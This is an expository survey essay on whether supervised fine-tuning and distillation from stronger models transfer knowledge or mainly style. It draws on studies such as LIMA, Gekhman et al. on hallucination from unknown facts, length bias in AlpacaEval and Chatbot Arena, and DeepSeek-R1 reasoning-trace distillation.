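"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B without a teacher model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from a collection of language tasks. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of Bard, Google's chatbot, in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a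 LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. In experiments with LLaMA 7B, more varied prompts and better answers raised the ratings, but more examples alone did not.

That is good evidence that 1,000 examples can produce answers that people like. It says less about ability, since the main measure was preference and a pleasant answer can be wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with tests that have known answers. They trained one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. (GPT-4o, acting as judge, nonetheless preferred the LIMA version's answers on 84% of the problems.)

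The gap was smaller on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts (21% against 36%). For example, to say which government post the actress in a certain film later held, the model must first identify the actress. The test had only 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about nine points.

### What more examples improve

Next, Raghavendra and colleagues varied the number of training examples. Their answers came from existing datasets for each task, so this too was not a study of one teacher. Across maths, coding, multi-hop questions and instruction following, in models from the Llama and Mistral families, accuracy followed a power law:

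$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on maths they found $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The formula then gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by

$$10^{1/7.66} \approx 1.35$$

In coding, $b$ was 23.43 for the same model, so ten times the data raised accuracy by only about a tenth. The maths curve must eventually flatten, since it would otherwise reach 100% at roughly 280,000 examples.

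GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had levelled off by 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. Total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, although in maths the difference was small ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93).

So a small dataset does not bring a model to its best performance, contrary to one of the claims that Raghavendra and colleagues read into the hypothesis. The extra examples might create a new ability or make the model better at using one it already has, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Two results support the second reading. Base models that started ahead stayed ahead at every amount of data, and larger models gained more from additional examples.

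The same paper has a more direct test of new knowledge. The team listed 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote one direct question and one that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer of that year's most streamed song. They compared the base model with a version they had already trained on multi-hop reasoning.

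| Version of Llama-3 8B | Question type | Before | After training on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base | Multi-hop | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Trained on reasoning first | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Trained on reasoning first | Multi-hop | 27% | 55% | 71% |

SFT can evidently add specific facts, since the base model rose from 8% to 65% on the direct questions. But the training data contained those same questions, so a high score requires only recall. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb and use new facts, but the figures only partly support this. Training on the events raised the multi-hop score by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-trained model, which already had most of its lead before that training. Its advantage was much clearer when the event was in the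 prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the reasoning-trained model gained 44.

### A restatement in bits

Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. If the program can use a model's weights, this length is

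$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that has access to them. For grade-school maths, a program that reaches 90% without any language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to cover both English and arithmetic. With a pretrained model it might need only a few instructions. The restated hypothesis is that there are many useful tasks that are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

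Nobody can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain compressed examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The program lengths don't include the original model's weights or standard software libraries.

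Some of the programs are tiny. Without adaptation, three open base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

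Before full post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a much larger program to reach its best maths score. The program was about 6 gigabytes, as large as the model itself. Full post-training reduced this to about 1.25 kilobytes, beyond which longer programs made little further difference. The best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training set, which may explain some of this.

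The comparison with untrained networks is the strongest evidence that pretraining matters. The best program for the pretrained Olmo3 7B got it to 67.6% on GSM8K, while the best program for the same model with random weights got it to only 1.1%.

This framework also lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer earlier critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a model can gain more from training than a few examples provide. This is consistent with the new definition, since a high target score may need far more information than a moderate one. Chen and colleagues had found that adjusting only a model's final layer recovers just part of the gain in maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs, and that they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can express.

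I would accept both replies only with the qualification that they save the hypothesis by weakening it. It no longer specifies how short a program has to be or how high it has to score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold because they see no principled way to choose one. Counting bits also can't separate style from facts. A list of every country with its capital takes up about four kilobytes, so a short program could contain a good deal of new knowledge on a narrow subject, but it can't contain the breadth of knowledge that separated ChatGPT from LLaMA.

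### Richer explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft offered a different reply to the 2023 results in *Orca* (2023). They argued that student models had been trained on the wrong kind of answer, because short chatbot replies contain little of the reasoning behind them. They asked for explanations instead, with instructions such as to think step by step and justify the answer, and collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. The student was again LLaMA 13B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B and about the same as ChatGPT, though well below GPT-4.

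Orca had far more training examples than earlier imitation models, and its prompts came from FLAN, a large collection of academic language tasks that resemble benchmark questions more than ShareGPT conversations do, so its gain could come partly from local imitation on many tasks. Its successor, Orca 2, also from 2023, trained students to choose a strategy to suit the task, such as answering directly or working step by step. In 2025, training on reasoning traces extended the same idea to much longer working, with large gains in mathematics.

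### Why facts transfer less easily than reasoning

Recent work suggests that learning from a teacher affects reasoning and factual recall differently, even when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from text. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) used open OLMo-2 chat models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters as teachers and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 as the student. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the student trained on another 60 billion while also learning to match the teacher's probabilities. Those 60 billion tokens were 400 times as many as in Gudibande and colleagues' largest run. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, this method improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

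The reason is the teacher's level of confidence. Suppose the student gives the right answer, "Dodoma", a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4. Ordinary training on a document that contains the answer pushes the token's score up by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but matching the teacher pushes it up by only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. He and colleagues found that their teachers were more confident on maths and instruction data than on general web text. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the 7B teacher was most confident and 5% of those on which it was least confident, so most of the facts still to learn were ones on which the teacher gave weak guidance.

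Their remedy was to train on the teacher's predictions only where its confidence is high, and on the document's own next token elsewhere. With the 7B teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% relative to ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. The method requires the teacher's probabilities and a corpus of real documents. Someone who has only a proprietary model's answers has no reliable text to use instead where the teacher's confidence is low.

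SFT on facts that a student can't recall can also make it worse at recalling facts that it could before. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, grouped Wikipedia facts by how often a base model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned five Llama models on one group at a time, without a teacher. After training on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, Llama-3 8B got 83.5% right on the test facts that it had originally completed most reliably. It got 93.2% of them right after training on 1,920 facts that it could already complete reliably.

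Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, whichever group they came from, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse. So few examples can't have supplied the answers to thousands of test questions, so the model must mostly have learned how to answer from them. This supports the same interpretation of the local imitation results on Natural Questions.

### Learning to guess

Training a student model on answers that contain facts it hasn't learned can also teach it to guess. An example that gives Dodoma as Tanzania's capital may teach it that fact, but thousands of such examples also teach it to name a city confidently whether or not it has learned the right one. Gudibande and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 and suggested that developers might do better not to imitate stronger models at all.

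*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 3,468 crowdsourced answers as training data. For each claim that required knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. The researchers then had gpt-5-mini remove the claims that failed, or replace the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

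When the resulting model was asked for 500 short biographies, evidence supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% for the model trained on the original answers. It became more reliable mainly by saying less. It declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the other model, and made about half as many supported claims.

A second experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training data, keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers and refusals fixed.

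| Known claims in the training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies declined, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

An even mixture of known and unknown claims did as much harm as unknown claims alone, although the answers were also shorter in the last row, so the comparison isn't perfect. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the first often declined to write about people it had little knowledge of. Perhaps refusals teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge only if the ordinary answers also stay within those limits. People wrote the original answers in these two experiments. A stronger chatbot's answers might contain more claims that are unknown to a small student, which could make the problem worse.

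### When the base model's abilities stay in place

Factual reliability can change without much effect on other skills. The models that Becker and colleagues trained on versions of the crowdsourced data all averaged within 2.1 points of one another on tests of coding, maths, instruction following and common misconceptions. Training the same base model on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, raised the average by 4.4 points. Instruction following rose from 57.5% to 71.7% and coding from 83.8% to 89.3%, but maths fell from 83.6% to 80.7%.

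Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to leave a base model's abilities largely unchanged when the data is small compared with the pretraining data, covers many subjects without much practice in any of them, and mostly contains finished answers without the working. The updates also have to be small enough not to overwrite what the model has learned. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says the dominant view is that SFT mainly draws out pretrained abilities, and the evidence supports that view under these conditions. But concentrated practice on one task can improve performance considerably, as the maths experiments show, and repeated training on specific facts can add those facts.

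The strength of the base model also affects how to interpret a student's scores. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 83.6% of GSM8K problems after training on 3,468 ordinary chat answers, while Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000. The two teams prompted their models differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but pretraining probably explains much more of such a large gap than the chat answers do. If a proprietary model had written the 3,468 answers, readers could easily have credited it with the 83.6%.

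## Why do imitation models seem better than they are?

People who compare chatbot answers often can't tell which one is true, so an imitation model that has copied the proprietary model's style can get high ratings even if it lacks that model's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues saw this with imitation models they trained. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a prompt and two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and asked which was better or whether they were equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the team used the majority rating. The 71 workers rated answers to 255 prompts, after the team had removed any prompts that closely resembled the training data. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

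That figure counts every tie in the student's favour. Raters preferred ChatGPT in the other 30% of pairs, so if 40% were ties, they preferred the student in 30% too and the two models were level. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that the raters couldn't tell which was right.

The ratings soon levelled off as the team added imitation data, but kept rising as it used larger base models. When the team used GPT-4 as the judge, the trends were the same, although GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the human raters did. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 shares some human biases, which makes its agreement with the raters less reassuring.

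The choice of prompts may also have made the imitation models look better. The team sensibly left out coding questions because crowdworkers can't review code reliably, but wrong code often fails visibly when someone runs it. Coding made up 16% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries.

### The actor-critic answer

The question about actor-critic methods shows how hard the raters' job was. Actor-critic methods and REINFORCE both train an agent by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, according to the rewards that follow. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the feedback less noisy. ChatGPT's answer included this point.

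The student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. It also wrote that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", but the actor is the policy. It ended by noting that the best choice depends on the problem, which is true of almost any two algorithms. It used technical terms from the subject, and its layout matched ChatGPT's. A rater who didn't know reinforcement learning would have had to look up each claim to find the errors, and workers who earn a fixed amount per comparison have little reason to do that.

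Style probably explains only part of the high ratings. Base LLaMA often failed to follow the instruction, while the imitation models stayed on task, and raters were right to reward that. Gudibande and colleagues infer the effect of style from high ratings, a close stylistic match and flat benchmark scores. They didn't test it by varying style while keeping the content fixed.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

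### How much length affects a model judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The model's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested several models with two prompts, one asking for concise answers and the other for answers as detailed as possible. The prompts don't change a model's weights, so the differences below come from how it answered.

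| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The last three columns show win rates after a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things, namely which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was:

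$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length difference is measured in standard deviations, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected win rate.

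Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so $\theta$ and the instruction term are both zero, and suppose $\phi$ is 1. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 68%. Without the length term, it is 50%.

On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave short answers, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and its rank by 20 places. An open Mistral-based model, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped 8 places. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

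Length bias doesn't help every imitation model. The correction more than doubled Alpaca's score, because Alpaca had learned to give short answers from text-davinci-003. A model trained on ChatGPT's longer answers would be more likely to benefit. Alpaca's score stayed below 7% in every column, so copying a chatbot's style doesn't guarantee a high rating when the opponent is much stronger.

The correction is incomplete. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still varied from 18.2% to 30.3%, perhaps partly because its concise answers left out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the corrected win rate of a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. The correction also leaves other biases, including a preference for lists and a model judge's preference for its own outputs. Dubois and colleagues suggest that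 adding terms to the regression could handle these.

### Length and formatting in human votes

People's votes show a similar pattern. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The site's ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression, which assigns each model a strength so that the difference between two strengths predicts who wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers to this regression: length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, the regression used the relative difference between answers A and B,

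$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

which it then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249. In an otherwise even match, one normalised unit of extra length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

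| Model | Overall rank | After style control | Rank on hard prompts | After style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Both small models fell well down the ranking, but LMSYS stresses that the analysis is observational. An answer that includes the working for a maths problem may be both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression would then attribute some real quality to style. The true effect of style could therefore be smaller than the drop in Grok-2-mini's rank suggests.

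The features that matter can also change as developers change their models. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the regression because newer models seemed more expressive than their predecessors. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality. Newer judges may be more or less biased than the ones in these studies, so the 2024 coefficients shouldn't be applied to them without checking.

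### Why a student might learn to guess

Biased judges explain why a wrong answer can get a good rating, but not why the student gives wrong answers so confidently. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggested that training on answers containing facts the student doesn't know teaches it to guess. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) had explained why imitation would have this effect. His argument was about models that imitate humans, but it applies equally to models that imitate stronger models.

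Suppose the teacher knows the capital of every country and always writes "The capital is" followed by the right name. For a country that the training data doesn't mention, the student gives three cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. Its best imitation of the teacher is to write the same words and pick a city according to those probabilities. Gao's formula for this is

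$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is the information that the teacher has and the student lacks, and $x$ is the answer. Sampling an answer this way is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as though the guess were an observed fact. The student would be wrong 70% of the time and sound as certain as the teacher. The training loss discourages it from expressing doubt, because the teacher never writes "I'm not sure", and any probability the student puts on those words is probability taken away from the teacher's answer.

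The same problem also affects skills. A student that is worse than its teacher at mental arithmetic will copy how often the teacher uses a calculator, and so use one too rarely. Conversely, a student that knows more than its teacher about a subject will learn to hide that knowledge. Gao considers it more dangerous when the student knows less, because nothing in the answer shows that the model has guessed.

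John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarised. His example was a model trained to name the spin-off about Han Solo when it had not been trained on any information about the film, *Solo*. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate more. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the student may also copy the teacher's "I don't know" on questions the student could have answered.

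Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. First, fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so training on the title *Solo* could simply teach the model the title. Second, in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, models hallucinated less after SFT than the base models did. The second objection is evidence against the claim that SFT always makes hallucination worse, but SFT may still do more harm when the training answers contain facts the model doesn't know.

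### Testing the argument with unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the narrower claim on PaLM 2-S, a proprietary Google base model. The questions and answers came from a database of Wikidata facts, not a teacher model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

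The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and the unknown ones had clearly harmed its performance.

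| Facts in the training data | All test questions: early stop | All test questions: 50 passes | Best-known facts: early stop | Best-known facts: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

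The bottom-right figure is the most worrying. After memorising only unknown facts, the model got barely half of the questions right that it had originally answered correctly every time. Accuracy on the same questions stayed above 97% when the model trained on facts it already knew well or fairly well, so the 50 passes can't be the only cause.

Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern in a linear equation:

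$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. For a dataset in which half the examples are unknown, the equation predicts about 40.1% when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The measured drop was similar, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect also appeared, though smaller, on types of question that were missing from the training data, so learning unknown facts about where places are can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

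The first objection to Goldberg was partly right, since fine-tuning can add the facts, but it does so slowly and makes the model less accurate on others. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has learned to guess, because the model always gave an answer in the main experiment and the team treated lower accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Large updates might instead have disrupted the stored facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another mechanism, in which learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. A student that has just learned "Dodoma" might then give it as the capital of Kazakhstan.

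Kang and colleagues (2024) support Gao and Schulman more directly. They found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses its training data gave to questions it didn't know. It should therefore answer confidently if those responses were confident, and say "I don't know" if that was the response it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues got a compatible result when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

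### What this means for students of a chatbot

Most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came after many passes over the training data, while Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers only once. This suggests that Gudibande's models didn't memorise enough unfamiliar facts to suffer the same damage, although their unusually high learning rate makes this less certain.

A student could still learn to guess early in training. PaLM 2-S always answered with a short name, so training couldn't make it more willing to answer. A chat student also learns whether to attempt a question and how many claims to make. It can learn these habits from the wording and length of the teacher's answers long before it learns the facts in them. This may be why Becker and colleagues, who trained on long answers, found that an equal mixture of known and unknown claims did so much harm.

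Gekhman and colleagues cite Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on text from either a pretrained model or the same kind of model with access to retrieved documents. The student was less factual when trained on the text produced with retrieved documents, probably because the documents introduced facts it didn't know. A proprietary teacher that knows much more than the student, or can search the web, could have the same effect. However, none of these experiments measured this with a frontier teacher, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model with short answers.

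### Separating style from substance

On factual questions, a student can appear to know more than its base model just because it answers in the expected form. Evaluators comparing the two should therefore give the base model a few example answers in the prompt, as Lin and colleagues did in their 2023 experiment.

Preference ratings still show which answers people like, but the evaluator should measure how much style contributes to them. The evaluator can collect a short and a long answer from the same student and measure how much its rating changes, which avoids some of the uncertainty of a regression on existing votes. The evaluator can also include answers with planted errors, like Wu and Aji's, and count how many the judges catch. If the judges miss most of them, their votes are weak evidence of accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues recommend harder prompts and raters who know the subject.

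The scoring must also stop rewarding guesses. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes one point for a correct answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Guessing never lowers the model's score unless wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

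Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model that always answered got 43% of all the questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained to say "I don't know" got about 36% right and 22% wrong, so its accuracy was lower. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores about 14 points per hundred questions, while the model that always answered scores −14. Any penalty above about a fifth of a point puts it ahead.

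## Do reasoning traces transfer more than answers do?

In mathematics and programming, a student model can learn much more from a teacher's reasoning traces than from its answers alone. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, so the training loss covers only one or two tokens. A trace can add thousands of tokens, most of them in small steps that follow from the text just before them.

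### One problem as an answer and as a trace

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prints a complete training example. It concerns the sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest value the sum can take, and the task is to find the one $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. The answer is 12.

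Training on the answer alone would make "12" more probable after this problem and teach little that applies to any other. The example also includes a short written solution of the kind a chatbot's user would normally see. This solution derives $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, calls the whole number $m$, and rearranges the equation into

$$(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$$

It then takes the factors 1 and 289 as the valid pair, without explaining why, and solves for $n$.

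The trace is much longer. The model first treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, which makes the sum the length of a path that ends 17 units across and $n^2$ units up. The shortest such path is a straight line, which would give the formula at once, but the model drops this idea and uses calculus instead. When it reaches the formula, it writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. Later it rejects the factors 17 and 17 because they would make $n$ zero. Before answering, it substitutes 12 and confirms that the square root of 21,025 is 145.

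A student trained on this trace practices rechecking a doubtful result and abandoning a case that fails, neither of which appears in the written solution. Writing out intermediate steps also helps the student on new problems. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough to solve a hard problem before the answer begins, but it can use the intermediate results it writes down in later steps.

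### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the *Nature* version) describes how it acquired these habits. Its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For maths and code, software could check the result, so nobody had to grade the steps. A precursor trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

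To make the students' training data, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each reasoning prompt several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The average example had 5,355 tokens, so the whole set had about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set of chat answers.

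DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on this data for two or three passes and did not use reinforcement learning on them. In the table, GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
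| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o in mathematics. It was far behind on programming and on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that facts transfer less easily than reasoning, but DeepSeek did not report a test of the students' plain factual recall.

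### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base

Qwen2.5 was already good at maths, so the students' scores alone don't show how much the traces contributed. DeepSeek therefore trained another copy of Qwen2.5-32B using only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
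|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's data | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Because the two models share a base, any test problems that Qwen had seen in pretraining should have helped both. The distilled model still scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME.

The way reinforcement learning assigns credit suggests why. For each problem, the model made 16 attempts, and the training method weighted attempt $i$ by how its reward $r_i$ compared with the others:

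$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so none counts as better than the rest. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 16 is then about 0.16%, so the model will almost never learn from that problem. A teacher's trace provides a successful attempt straight away, and SFT trains the student on every token of it.

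The comparison, however, leaves out the compute used to build the teacher. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its precursor and create the data. A developer who already has access to a better model can skip most of this work. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### A thousand traces from a proprietary teacher

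In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a proprietary teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which returned its reasoning trace along with the answer through its interface. They collected traces for 59,029 questions, then removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes with 16 GPUs.

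| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After SFT on 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same student with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |

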